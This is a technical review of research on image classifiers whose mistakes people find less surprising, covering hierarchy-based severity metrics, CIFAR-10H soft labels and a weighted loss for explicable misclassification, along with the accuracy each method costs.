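# Image classifiers whose mistakes surprise people less, and what this costs in accuracy

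## What makes a mistake surprising, and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as dog, wolf or airplane. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, and researchers compare them mainly by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-ranked label is correct. Top-1 error is the remaining share. Top-1 accuracy depends only on how many mistakes a classifier makes, so labeling three dogs as wolves lowers it as much as labeling them as airplanes, although a person could much more easily mistake a dog for a wolf. A surprising mistake is a wrong label that a person would find unreasonable for the image.

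Researchers have tried to make surprising mistakes rarer by collecting many people's opinions on each image, changing the training objective, changing the rule that picks the final label, and training on human judgments of similarity. The published numbers make it hard to tell how much accuracy these methods lose, partly because some common measures mix how bad the mistakes are with how many there are.

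### From pixels to a label

A classifying network computes one raw score for every label on its list. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

and the program outputs the label with the largest $p_k$.

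During training, a loss function measures how well these probabilities match the known answer, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for a single image is $-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$. If the photograph shows a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, the loss is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. The loss is the same whether the other 0.3 is all on "wolf" or all on "airplane", because the formula uses only the probability of the correct label. The gradient, which determines how training changes the scores, doesn't depend on what the labels mean either. It lowers each wrong label's score in proportion to that label's current probability. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) describes this standard setup as agnostic about relationships between classes.

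Image classifiers tend to confuse categories that look alike, so their mistakes are not random. Dogs look like wolves, and a network that has learned to respond to fur and snouts will tend to give both labels some probability on the same picture. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, found this pattern before deep networks became dominant in the field. They ordered 7,404 categories by their place in WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns by "is a kind of", and tabulated which categories their classifiers confused. The confusions formed blocks along the table's diagonal, with animals mistaken for other animals and artifacts for other artifacts. The blocks repeated at finer levels, with a good deal of noise. Bertinetto and colleagues compared neural networks' mistakes with random pairs of ImageNet images and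 found that the distances between labels had substantially different distributions in the two cases. A network trained with cross-entropy therefore already makes some reasonable mistakes because of what things look like, and any method for making mistakes less surprising has to improve on that.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

When people call a classifier's mistakes predictable, they may mean that the mistakes are plausible, that they are like human mistakes, or that people can foresee them. Mistakes have some of these properties without the others more often than the literature's vocabulary suggests.

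A mistake is plausible if the wrong label makes sense to someone who sees it next to the image. Deng and colleagues give the example of a redshank, a wading bird, which a person might mistake for a red-backed sandpiper but almost never for a home appliance. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge by hand and put most of them into 161 groups, guided by whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse the members. French horn and cornet share a group, so mistaking one for the other counts as only a minor error. Plausibility in this sense depends mostly on the two labels, so a script can score it from a file of predictions.

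Human-like error is a stricter standard than plausible error, because the classifier has to get the same images wrong as people do, and ideally give the same wrong answers. A network that calls a dog a wolf in a sharp, well-lit close-up makes a plausible mistake that no person would have made. Error consistency measures how much two sets of errors overlap beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2020 on a 16-class version of ImageNet. As Peychev and colleagues summarise the result, convolutional networks (the dominant design of the time) made errors remarkably similar to one another's, but their consistency with human errors was barely above chance.

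A mistake is foreseeable if a person can tell, before seeing the classifier's answer, that it is likely to be wrong. For example, a classifier might give absurd labels to nearly every photograph taken at night. People would not fail on those photographs, but a user who has noticed the pattern knows when to double-check. A classifier that only confuses dogs with wolves, with no visible pattern in which photographs it gets wrong, gives its user no such warning. Foreseeability is probably the most useful of the three properties for someone who has to rely on the output, but it also takes the most work to measure because it requires an experiment with users.

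How harmful a mistake is is a separate question from how surprising it is. *H²EDL* (2026), a method for classifying into hierarchies, uses skin images as its motivating example. A loss that only registers right and wrong counts confusing two subtypes of mole the same as calling a melanoma benign, although the clinical consequences are very different. Calling a melanoma benign may well be a plausible mistake, but it can kill the patient. Bertinetto and colleagues give a similar example for self-driving cars, where mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters far less than mistaking a person for a tree.

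### Measuring a mistake on a tree

Nearly all the numerical work on better mistakes measures plausibility using a class hierarchy, a tree that groups the labels into broader and broader categories. Here is a small example, with the height of each category in brackets.

```
thing (3)
├── animal (2)
│   ├── canine (1): dog, wolf
│   └── feline (1): house cat, lion
└── vehicle (2)
    ├── aircraft (1): airplane, helicopter
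    └── road vehicle (1): bus, truck
```

The height of a node is the length of the longest path from it down to a label, so labels have height 0. A mistake's score is the height of the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of the true and predicted labels, the smallest category that contains both. A dog labelled as a wolf scores 1, as a lion 2, and as an airplane 3. A correct answer scores 0. The gaps are wider on the much taller WordNet tree. In one example from Deng and colleagues, a whipsnake scores 3 when labelled as a ribbon snake and 16 when labelled as a sundial.

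These heights are more like a logarithmic scale than a linear one. In a tree where every category splits in two, each step up doubles the number of labels the classifier could have confused, and in WordNet a step can more than double it. A drop of a few tenths in the average height can therefore matter more than it seems to.

There are two ways to average the scores, and confusing them has caused some trouble. Mean mistake severity is the average LCA height over the wrongly classified images only. Hierarchical distance at 1 is the average over all test images, with zeros for the correct ones. Take ten photographs of dogs, of which a classifier gets seven right, calls two wolves and calls one an airplane. The heights of the mistakes are 1, 1 and 3, so mean severity is 5/3, or about 1.67. Distance at 1 is 5/10, or 0.5. The two are linked by the error rate, since with $M$ mistakes among $N$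 images, and $h_i$ the height for image $i$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} h_i \;=\; \frac{M}{N} \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{mistakes}} h_i .$$

Distance at 1 equals top-1 error times mean severity. In the example, 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5. Bertinetto and colleagues trained a small network with plain cross-entropy on a 608-class subset of ImageNet and report a top-1 error of 31.58%, a mean severity of 6.97 and a distance at 1 of 2.20, which matches 0.3158 × 6.97. The tree for that dataset has height 13, so for the average mistake, the lowest category containing both the predicted and the true class is about halfway up.

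A paper can report a lower distance at 1 because its classifier makes fewer mistakes, even if the kinds of mistakes stay the same. A classifier can lower its mean severity by adding mild mistakes to the severe ones it already makes, which is why Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) prefer distance at 1 in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*.

Hierarchical distance at k extends the second average to the first k labels in the ranking. If a classifier ranks the labels for a dog photograph as dog, wolf, lion, the heights are 0, 1 and 2, and the distance at 3 is 1. If another classifier ranks them as dog, airplane, bus, the heights are 0, 3 and 3, and the distance is 2, even though both classifiers got the image right. Each image has only one correct label, so at least k−1 of the k labels must be wrong. This makes the distance much higher than at k = 1 (5.63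 at k = 5 for the network just mentioned), and it reflects the quality of the runners-up more than the quality of the top answer. The measure matters when a person or a later program looks at several candidates.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ a lot in how severe their mistakes are. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two networks on a small test set of 219 images, covering 82 species of diatoms (single-celled algae). The first network predicts the broader taxonomic ranks as well as the species, while the second predicts only the species. Both name the right species for 69.4% of the images and make 67 mistakes. Of the first network's mistakes, 62 are within the correct genus, compared with 45 of the second's.

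Height in the WordNet tree doesn't always match surprise, because WordNet organises words by meaning rather than by how things look. Deng and colleagues noticed that tuna as a food and tuna as a fish sit in distant branches, so a classifier that confuses them is penalised heavily for a mistake nobody would find odd. The scale is also coarse. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) criticises a related score, based on the depth of the common ancestor, because it cannot distinguish between wrong predictions further down the tree. LCA height has a similar problem, because in the tree above, a dog labelled as a house cat and a dog labelled as a lion both score 2. Other formulas based on a tree are also affected by any flaws in it. Bertinetto and colleagues tried the Jiang-Conrath distance and saw no meaningful difference from LCA height. *How Finely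 Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, counts how many ranks one has to climb from the true label to reach a group that includes the prediction. For a frog, the wrong frog family scores 1 and a mouse scores 3.

### The benchmarks

Five datasets recur in this field. The two CIFAR sets contain images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet here means the 1,000-class version from the 2012 challenge. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives its size as 1.3 million training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. Bertinetto and colleagues prepared the last two sets in the table for work on hierarchies. For tieredImageNet-H, they trimmed the WordNet graph into a tree, because a noun in WordNet can have several parents. For iNaturalist-19, a collection of volunteers' photographs of organisms,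 they could use the biological taxonomy unchanged.

| Dataset | Classes | Size | Source of the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60,000 images | none supplied |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 60,000 images | 20 broad groups of five classes, from the dataset's makers |
| ImageNet (2012 challenge) | 1,000 | about 1.45 million images | WordNet |
| tieredImageNet-H | 608 | a large subset of ImageNet | WordNet, trimmed to a tree of height 13 |
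| iNaturalist-19 | 1,010 | the public 2019 images, split 70/15/15 | biological taxonomy, 8 levels |

Severity figures from different rows cannot be compared because the trees have different heights. A mean severity of 3 would be poor on a four-level tree but excellent on tieredImageNet-H.

### How the ImageNet challenge dropped its hierarchical measure

The ImageNet challenge, the field's main competition, ran every year from 2010. In its first two years, it gave each entry both a flat score and a hierarchical score, which measured mistakes on a tree. Under the rules of ImageNet (2010), each program could return up to five labels per image, and only the best one counted. The flat score was the share of images for which none of the labels was right. The hierarchical score was the LCA height of the closest label, averaged over all images. ImageNet (2011) kept both scores and divided the heights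 by the maximum possible height. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains the intuition that confusing two breeds of dog does less harm than confusing a dog with a container ship.

From 2012 on, the ImageNet organizers used only the flat top-5 score. Their reason was that top-5, top-1 and hierarchical error had all ranked the results in the same order, and top-5 was the simplest. ImageNet's published results table for 2010 mostly supports this. The flat and hierarchical rankings of the eleven teams' best entries differ only in the order of the third and fourth teams, from the University of Tokyo and UC Irvine. The winning team submitted one entry tuned for the flat score and another tuned for the hierarchical score, and the two had almost the same hierarchical scores, 2.114 and 2.111.

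The identity from the previous pages explains most of this agreement, because the challenge's hierarchical score was also an average over all images, and therefore the product of how often an entry failed and how badly. Dividing the published hierarchical score by the published failure rate gives the average height per failed image. Among the ten best teams, this ranged only from about 7.5 to 8.9, while the failure rate ranged from 28% to 75%, so the failure rate mostly determined the ranking. The organisers had found that the combined score added little information to the failure rate. They had not shown that all classifiers make equally bad mistakes, which a score averaged over the mistakes alone would have tested directly.

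Bertinetto and colleagues argue that the deep network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 set a precedent for later work by becoming famous for its flat top-k results. In 2019 they computed the severity of each mistake for a series of well-known ImageNet networks and found that top-1 error had fallen sharply over the years, but the distribution of severities had hardly changed. They suspected that this was at least partly because few people still trained networks with information about how the classes relate.

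A later and much larger study suggests the opposite. Peychev and colleagues sorted the ImageNet errors of 962 models by type. They first set aside answers that were actually correct, then confusions between similar classes, then errors with another recognisable explanation, such as naming an object that usually appears alongside the true one. They called the remaining errors severe model failures. The share of such failures among all errors dropped markedly as accuracy rose, and models with more training data made fewer of them even at equal accuracy.

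Both findings can be true. The later study covers models trained on up to billions of images and does not use LCA height. A flaw in the ImageNet labels also probably affects the older result. Each image has only one label, but many show several things. Peychev and colleagues reproduce a picture labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. A network that answers "barn" has correctly named something in the picture, but it gets close to the worst possible score because oxen and barns share an ancestor only near the top of the WordNet tree. Missing labels like this account for up to 60% of a model's counted errors, and the share grows as models improve. They would keep the average severity high even if the genuine mistakes were becoming milder.

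## Training on many people's labels for each image: CIFAR-10H

A dataset with one label per image doesn't record how much people disagree about what the image shows. If seven out of ten people see a cat in a blurred photograph and the other three see a dog, the label is just "cat". In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured this disagreement for 10,000 images and trained networks on it. These networks classified slightly more images correctly than networks trained on ordinary labels, and the probability they gave each label was closer to the share of people who chose it.

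### Collecting the labels

Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 200 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, 20 from each class. The ten class names surrounded each image, and the person clicked one as quickly and accurately as possible. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. That left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

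In CIFAR-10H, the soft label for an image is the share of people who chose each class. If 36 of 51 people click "cat" and 15 click "dog", the label is 0.71 cat, 0.29 dog and zero for the other eight classes. People disagreed little on most images, and about 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty.

CIFAR-10 was chosen because its tiny pictures are harder to label with certainty, and many are close to the boundary between two classes. People rarely misjudge a sharp photograph when the categories don't overlap, so fifty labels for it would provide little more information than one.

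### What "70% cat, 30% dog" adds

Cross-entropy extends easily to soft labels. With $t_k$ for the share of people who chose label $k$ and $p_k$ for the network's probability, the loss for one image is

$$-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$$

which reduces to the usual formula when everyone agrees. Training then moves the score of each label in proportion to $t_k - p_k$. Suppose the network currently gives a picture 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck:

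| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Push from the single label "cat" | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Push from "70% cat, 30% dog" | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The single label pushes "dog" down twice as hard as "truck". The soft label pushes "dog" up and "truck" down.

This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the human shares, and a network that matched them would still rank "cat" first. So minimizing the loss doesn't inherently conflict with top-1 accuracy, as long as most people agree with the official label.

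A fixed penalty for confusing cats with trucks can also make the network favour "dog" over "truck" when it mislabels a cat, but the penalty is the same for every cat picture, so it carries no information about which cats look like dogs. Per-image soft labels provide that information. A cat that everyone recognises keeps a target of 100% cat, while the picture labelled 70% cat and 30% dog also serves as a weak example of a dog. The network can therefore learn which visual features lie between the two classes, which could plausibly help it classify more images correctly.

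Peterson and colleagues also give a statistical argument. A classifier should have low loss on future images, some of which will be ambiguous. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way are cats and 30% are dogs, a network that answers "cat" with 99% confidence has an average loss of about 1.39 on them, because its loss is very high whenever the animal is a dog. A network that answers 70/30 has an average loss of 0.61. Training on the majority label is only optimal if the chance of every other label is zero. The argument assumes that people's votes are a good estimate of those chances. If people systematically mistake a certain kind of cat for a dog, the network will learn the same mistake.

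Instead of averaging the votes into a soft label, one can train on a single person's answer, drawn at random each time the image comes up. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that the average gradient with respect to the class scores is exactly the same as with the soft label, with some added noise on the images people disagree about. When they kept each drawn label fixed for 50 passes through the data, the network fit the human labels much worse (a cross-entropy of 0.67, against 0.50 with a new draw on every pass).

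### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

In their first experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 9,000 at a time, because only those images have the human labels. They tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training. They trained each of eight convolutional architectures separately with the soft labels and with the ordinary labels for the same images.

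Average accuracy rose from 83.5% with ordinary labels to 84.5% with soft labels. The researchers expected a bigger benefit on out-of-distribution images, so they built a test set, ImageNet-Far, from shrunken ImageNet pictures of related but different things. Its deer category includes gazelles and ibexes, and its horse category includes zebras. Accuracy on this set rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Soft labels gave higher accuracy for every architecture on every test set.

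Cross-entropy against the correct labels improved more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far. The networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This probably explains much of the improvement, because cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily.

I'm cautious about the one-point gain on CIFAR-10 because 9,000 images is a small training set and 83.5% is a low score for this benchmark.

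The second experiment is closer to normal practice. Peterson and colleagues trained each network first on the usual 50,000 images, then on 9,000 of the human-labelled images, and tested it on the remaining 1,000. They report that the human labels did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, but give no figures.

### How close the networks came to people

For the second experiment, the paper reports cross-entropy against the human label distributions of the held-out images. Lower is better, but the figure can't reach zero because people disagree about the labels. One rival method, mixup, blends two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. This produces soft labels without asking several people to label each image.

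| Labels in the last stage of training | VGG | DenseNet | ResNet (pre-activation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No last stage | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Human soft labels | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| One person's label, drawn afresh each time | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The human labels give the best results in all three columns, although mixup achieves most of the same improvement on DenseNet. Averaging the human labels over each class, so that every cat gets the same target, gave a worse fit than the per-image labels (0.42 on VGG), which supports the idea that the details of individual images matter. Better architectures didn't help by themselves. Before the last stage, the most accurate of the eight networks was not among the three closest to people.

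Peterson and colleagues treat this cross-entropy as a measure of how reasonable a network's errors are. It is an indirect measure because it averages over all images, as hierarchical distance at 1 does, and also improves when a network is suitably uncertain about images it classifies correctly. In the first experiment, they also found that the networks' second choices matched people's about 5% better on average. Neither measure counts how often a network makes a surprising mistake, such as labeling a dog an airplane. Such mistakes probably became rarer, but the results don't show by how much.

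### Images altered to fool the network

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Peterson and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the network's loss. They compared networks from the second experiment that were trained on either ordinary or human labels in the last stage.

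| Architecture | Accuracy under attack, ordinary labels | Accuracy under attack, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 7% | 8% |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% |
| ResNext | 25% | 24% |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% |
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 17% | 29% |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% |

Accuracy rose for five architectures, fell slightly for two and stayed the same for one, with the average rising from about 21% to 24.5%. Cross-entropy under attack roughly halved for every architecture, but lower confidence alone would produce some of that drop. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that repeats such small steps many times, reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels. The soft labels therefore don't protect against a persistent attacker, although the loss rose more slowly with them.

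### The cost of fifty opinions

Peterson and colleagues paid each participant $1.50, or about $3,900 in total. At the same rate, 51 judgments for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would cost roughly half a million dollars, assuming that choosing among 1,000 labels takes no longer than choosing among ten. They concede that the method doesn't immediately seem to scale to larger training sets, but note that researchers often spend comparable sums on computing to find better architectures. They also suggest collecting extra labels only for the ambiguous images.

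Another way to save on labelling is to ask fewer people for more information about each image. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to give an image's most probable label and its probability, an optional second label and its probability, and any labels that definitely did not apply. If someone answered 70% truck and 20% automobile, the remaining 10% went to the classes that person had not ruled out. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 mostly ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, with about six annotators each.

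Collins and colleagues then trained networks on 7,000 images, of which 900 had soft labels and the rest ordinary ones. Cross-entropy against held-out CIFAR-10H labels was 2.03 with ordinary labels throughout, 1.33 with CIFAR-10H labels for the 900 images and 1.37 with CIFAR-10S labels, so labels from six people per image worked about as well as labels from 51. Their main comparisons don't include top-1 accuracy. CIFAR-10S used fewer people per image but about twice as much of their time. Each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with about 1.8 for a CIFAR-10H click, so labeling an image took 192 seconds rather than about 92. The method makes most sense where annotators are scarce, as in medicine.

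Collecting a few votes per image may be more useful than collecting many and keeping only the majority label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller surveys by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the CIFAR-10H distributions. With five votes, training on soft labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.59 against the full human distributions, and training on one of the five votes at a time gave 0.56. Training on the majority label from the full set of votes gave 0.73. Drawing single votes did better than averaging them at every survey size, but with only five runs per setting, none of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

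### Do the soft labels themselves raise accuracy?

Asking many people to label an image also corrects errors in the original labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) object that Peterson and colleagues didn't separate this benefit from the benefit of soft labels. To separate the two, they collected about six opinions per image on two sets of digits and trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels.

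On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the new majority labels changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.7 points. Replacing majority labels with soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 points on the digits people disagreed about. The second set contained artificial blends of two digits, and people's majority answer differed from the original label for about a third of them. On this set, the corrected labels alone added 9 to 15 points on the images where all annotators agreed, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. The objection therefore matters a great deal for a badly labelled dataset, but soft labels helped on both datasets. Pavlovic and colleagues consider better calibration on difficult images the larger benefit, and warn against assuming that the results carry over to natural photographs.

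For CIFAR-10H, the majority vote offers the same control. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 of the images and tested it on the other 2,000, ten times over:

| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 |
| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 |

Training on soft labels beat training on the majority vote by 1.2 points, though the spread between runs was about one point. Peterson and colleagues found about the same gain, so corrected labels probably don't explain theirs. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the target evenly onto all the other labels, helped little, so softening the labels isn't enough by itself. Mixup had the highest accuracy but the worst calibration, so someone who wants only higher accuracy can get it without collecting labels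 from fifty people for each image.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) did not find this gain in accuracy. The study used 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, selected to cover all levels of disagreement, and trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with soft labels, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distributions, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 0.60 with majority labels to 0.41 with soft labels. Training could not change the network's image features, which may be why only the probabilities improved.

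Singh and colleagues also tested two language datasets. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on one and stayed level on the other. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises the first of these comparisons for leaving out label smoothing and not varying the number of annotators.

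## Penalising the mistakes people call unreasonable: the explicable misclassification study

Asking fifty people about every photograph is expensive, and for many mistakes the particular photograph hardly matters. Most people would find it odd if a classifier called a dog an airplane, whichever dog it was. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, therefore described people's expectations with one number for each pair of classes and built those numbers into the training loss. They call a mistake explicable if it fits what people expect of the classifier and inexplicable if it doesn't.

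Their best version lost 0.7 points of top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10, while two others lost about 6 and 8 points. It is harder to tell whether the mistakes became less surprising, because the 2020 paper and its 2021 revision measure this differently and get conflicting results.

### Three ways to fill in the table

The method needs a table of weights, $W$, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. A high entry means people would find the confusion understandable. Olmo and colleagues filled in the table for CIFAR-10 in three ways.

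The first reuses CIFAR-10H. Averaging its labels over all the images of a class gives a single row for that class.

For the second, Olmo and colleagues ran their own survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They showed each person a grid of 36 images for each of the ten classes and asked how understandable it would be if the system mistook that class for each of the other nine. Answers ran from 0 ("highly unreasonable") to 4 ("highly reasonable"). Two questions asking people to recognise a triangle and a circle caught careless or automated responses. Of 50 participants, 46 gave valid answers. Each earned $2 for about ten minutes' work.

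The third source needs no new labels because it uses path similarity, a function that comes with WordNet. The similarity of two words is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. In the small tree used earlier to explain LCA height, dog and wolf are two steps apart, so their similarity is 1/3. Dog and lion score 1/5, dog and airplane score 1/7, and a word scores 1 with itself.

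CIFAR-10H records how often people confuse two classes, while the survey records how reasonable they would find the same mistake from a machine. Few people mistake a truck for a car in a clear picture, but many would find the mistake reasonable in a program. The similarity between trucks and automobiles is easier to see in the survey and WordNet tables than in the averaged CIFAR-10H labels. Tables of actual confusions also contain little information about very different classes. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) tabulated the confusions of Mechanical Turk workers on 100 ImageNet classes. Workers rarely confused coarse categories but often confused fine-grained ones, and the confusions were neither uniform nor symmetric.

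WordNet has the opposite problem, because its similarities fall slowly with distance and never reach zero. In the small tree, the eight similarities in the row for "dog" add up to about 2.3. Dividing by that total to get a target gives only 43% to "dog" and 25% to the four vehicles together. The scaling matters more when there are more classes. If the average similarity to a wrong class were 0.05, the similarities to ImageNet's 999 wrong classes would add up to about 50, against 1 for the correct class.

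Olmo and colleagues report that the survey required 460 additional labels, compared with 511,400 for CIFAR-10H. They seem to count one label for each class that each of the 46 people assessed. Each class required nine ratings, so the survey collected 4,140 in total. It still cost far less than CIFAR-10H, with payments of $100 compared with about $3,900.

The saving shrinks as the number of classes grows. CIFAR-100 has 4,950 pairs of classes, or 9,900 if people judge mistaking a boy for a girl separately from mistaking a girl for a boy. ImageNet has nearly a million ordered pairs. Olmo and colleagues suggest showing each participant only some of the possible confusions, which requires more participants. In their own experiments on the larger datasets, they used WordNet instead.

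### The penalty works as a soft label

The paper presents its method as a weighted loss, in which $W_{ij}$ encodes the penalty for labelling an image of class $i$ as class $j$. The formula simply replaces the usual target with row $i$ of the table. With cross-entropy as the underlying loss, an image of class $i$ contributes

$$-\sum_j W_{ij} \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$. This is the soft-label loss from the CIFAR-10H experiments, except that all images of a class share one target.

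Suppose the row for "dog" is 0.6 dog, 0.3 wolf and 0.1 airplane. The loss for a picture of a dog then depends on the prediction as follows:

| Probabilities for dog, wolf, airplane | Top label | Cross-entropy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | dog | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | dog | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | dog | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | wolf | 0.80 | 0.99 |
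| 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | airplane | 0.80 | 1.45 |

The last two rows show the intended effect, with a much lower weighted loss for the wolf even though ordinary cross-entropy is the same for both mistakes. But the network that is almost certain of the correct answer has the highest weighted loss in the table. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the target, so training pushes a probability of 0.01 for "airplane" up towards 0.1.

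In a poster summarising the work, Olmo and colleagues say that egregious mistakes should make the loss infinite and explicable ones should not. This formula doesn't achieve that. A network that puts all its probability on "wolf" has an infinite loss, because it gives "dog" and "airplane" a probability of zero. A network that puts all its probability on "dog" also has an infinite loss.

A loss that penalised mistakes directly would behave differently. It could set a penalty for each wrong class and add up the penalties, weighted by the network's probabilities. With penalties of 0 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 10 for "airplane", the total would be lowest for a network that was certain of "dog". The soft-label loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the target, so the network's confidence may not reflect its accuracy. A network that matched the target above would give "dog" a probability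 of 60% on every picture of a dog, even if it was right about nine out of ten of them.

As with per-image soft labels, the optimum still ranks "dog" first, but by a smaller margin than ordinary training gives. The raw score for "dog" exceeds the score for "wolf" by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so an error of that size in the scores is enough to change the answer. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps widening the gap, which is already 4.6 in the first row of the table. With per-image labels, only the ambiguous pictures get a narrow margin. This is probably one reason why class-level targets reduced accuracy and per-image ones didn't.

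### What the lemma covers

The revised paper includes a mathematical argument that the loss discourages inexplicable mistakes. Lemma 1 gives a condition under which the loss rises as the network becomes more confident in a distant class.

One can see where such a condition comes from by fixing the probability of the correct class and letting the network divide the rest between a close class $c$ and a far class $f$. Moving a little probability from $c$ to $f$ changes the loss at the rate

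$$\frac{W_c}{p_c} - \frac{W_f}{p_f}$$

which is positive only when $p_f / p_c$ is greater than $W_f / W_c$. In other words, the loss discourages confidence in the far class once that class has more than its allotted share of the leftover probability. Below that share, the loss encourages it.

Olmo and colleagues plot the loss for several pairs of weights. With weights of 0.4 for the close class and 0.05 for the far one, the far class is allotted a ninth of the leftover probability, so the loss rises over nearly the whole range. With 0.1 and 0.05, both classes are inexplicable, and the loss starts to rise only when the far class has more than a third of the leftover probability. They note that the loss no longer rises steadily in this case, or with weights of 0.4 and 0.5, where both confusions are explicable. They also concede that when no possible mistake would surprise anyone, ordinary cross-entropy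 pushes harder towards the correct class.

The argument is about the value of the loss for a single image with given probabilities, so it doesn't establish which label a trained network will rank first on a new image. Users usually see only the top label, and a network could move closer to the target on every image without changing any top labels. It could also start making mistakes on images it used to get right. We therefore need experiments to find out whether there are fewer surprising mistakes.

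### How much accuracy it cost

For CIFAR-10, Olmo and colleagues trained a ResNet-v2, a common convolutional network, once with ordinary labels and once with each table. For CIFAR-100, they took an ordinarily trained VGG network and fine-tuned it (continued its training) with the WordNet weights. The revision adds a ResNet with WordNet weights on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Source of weights | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with weights | Change in points |
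|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | survey | 91.85% | 91.17% | −0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | WordNet | 91.85% | 86.03% | −5.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | averaged human labels | 91.85% | 83.61% | −8.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | WordNet | 70.48% | 70.63% | +0.15 |
| ImageNet | WordNet | 79.68% | 78.74% | −0.94 |

The paper reports a single figure for each network, with no repeated runs or error bars. On CIFAR-10, the survey-trained network misclassified 68 more of the 10,000 test images than the standard one, a gap that could plausibly arise between two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The drops of 6 and 8 points are much too large to explain this way.

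A less accurate network also makes more mistakes, so a smaller share of them must be surprising just to keep the number of surprising mistakes level. On CIFAR-10, the standard network made 815 mistakes and the WordNet-trained one made 1,397. For the WordNet-trained network to make fewer surprising mistakes in total, the surprising share of its mistakes would have to be at least 42% lower than the standard network's. With averaged labels, the share would have to halve. The survey-trained network made 883 mistakes, so a reduction of about 8% would be enough. On ImageNet, the required reduction is between 4% and 5%.

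Olmo and colleagues take the small gain on CIFAR-100 as a sign that the weighted loss acts as a regulariser, which stops the network from fitting its training images too closely. The gain is only 15 images (7 in the 2020 version, which gives 70.55%), so chance could easily account for it. The comparison is also uneven because the fine-tuned network had more training than the standard one. A fair control would fine-tune the same network for the same time with ordinary labels.

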